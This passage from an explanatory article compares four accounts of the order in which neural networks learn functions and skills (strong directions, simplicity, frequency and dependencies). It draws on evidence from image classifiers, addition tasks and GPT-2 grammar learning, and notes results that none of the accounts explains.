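Dependencies can produce a learning order even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) finds that networks trained on such inputs learn a target function in stages. How hard the function is to learn depends on its "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to bring in at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those before it. The function x₁x₂x₃ looks simpler but is much harder to learn, because it has a leap of 3. With d inputs, the computation needed grows roughly as d raised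 to a power that increases with the leap.

### Comparing the predictions

| What changes | Strong directions | Simplicity | Frequency | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same order, except for directions of similar strength | Same stages, but different units may do each job | Same order, except for skills of similar frequency | Parts before wholes, while unrelated skills can swap |
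| Architecture | Same order if both designs treat all directions alike | New order if different functions become simple | Same order | Same order if both break the task down in the same way |
| Data mixture | New order if the strengths change | Same order while simple patterns still predict the answer | Skills that become more common move earlier | Parts before wholes, but later if the parts are rare |
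| Model size | Same order | Same order, with larger models reaching more complex functions | Same order, with larger models reaching rarer skills | Same order, with larger models reaching longer chains |

All four explanations predict that small and large models learn things in the same order. That is encouraging for forecasting, but comparing sizes therefore does little to show which explanation is right. Other comparisons distinguish between them better.

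Convolutional networks agree much more with one another than with fully connected networks on the order in which they learn pictures. Simplicity can explain this, because a fully connected network may need many units to detect a pattern that a single convolutional filter can detect anywhere in a picture. Frequency and the strengths of patterns in the raw pictures can't explain it, because both kinds of network see the same pictures equally often.

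Networks learn some things before others even when they see them equally often. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, and a network normally sees each picture once per epoch, yet networks reliably learn some pictures first. The frequency of features, such as a common texture, could still matter, but we can't use it to predict the order until someone identifies the features. In the addition task, every answer has a thousands digit and a units digit, so frequency doesn't explain why models learn one before the other.

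Adding example sentences to a small GPT-2's training text improved its accuracy on most of the grammar rules that were hardest for it, although accuracy on one rule didn't improve. This supports the idea that, at least for rare constructions, how often a construction appears in the training text affects when networks learn it.

By contrast, simplicity, frequency or both could explain the progression from single words to longer n-grams. A word pair is more complex than a single word, and it is also no more common than either of its words.

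Some results fit none of the four explanations well. For example, some of the addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained succeeded and others failed. The explanations concern when a network learns something, and they give no clear reason why runs with the same data and design would differ in this way. One possible mechanism is an early random lead that grows, as in the attention equation, but the theory behind that equation describes which unit comes to perform a function and doesn't explain why sometimes no unit does.

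Models learned some composite tasks before one of their parts, which is hard to explain if composites strictly depend on their parts. Liu and colleagues claim only that composites come after their parts "most often". A looser rule, that parts help but are not required, allows these exceptions but is less useful for predicting the order in which models learn tasks.

Forgetting is also poorly explained. Networks' use of simple statistics rises and then falls, which accounts for some forgetting. For example, a model does well on one grammar rule only while it behaves like an n-gram model. But in GPT-2, features such as token frequency were far better predictors of when models learned a token than of how much they forgot it.
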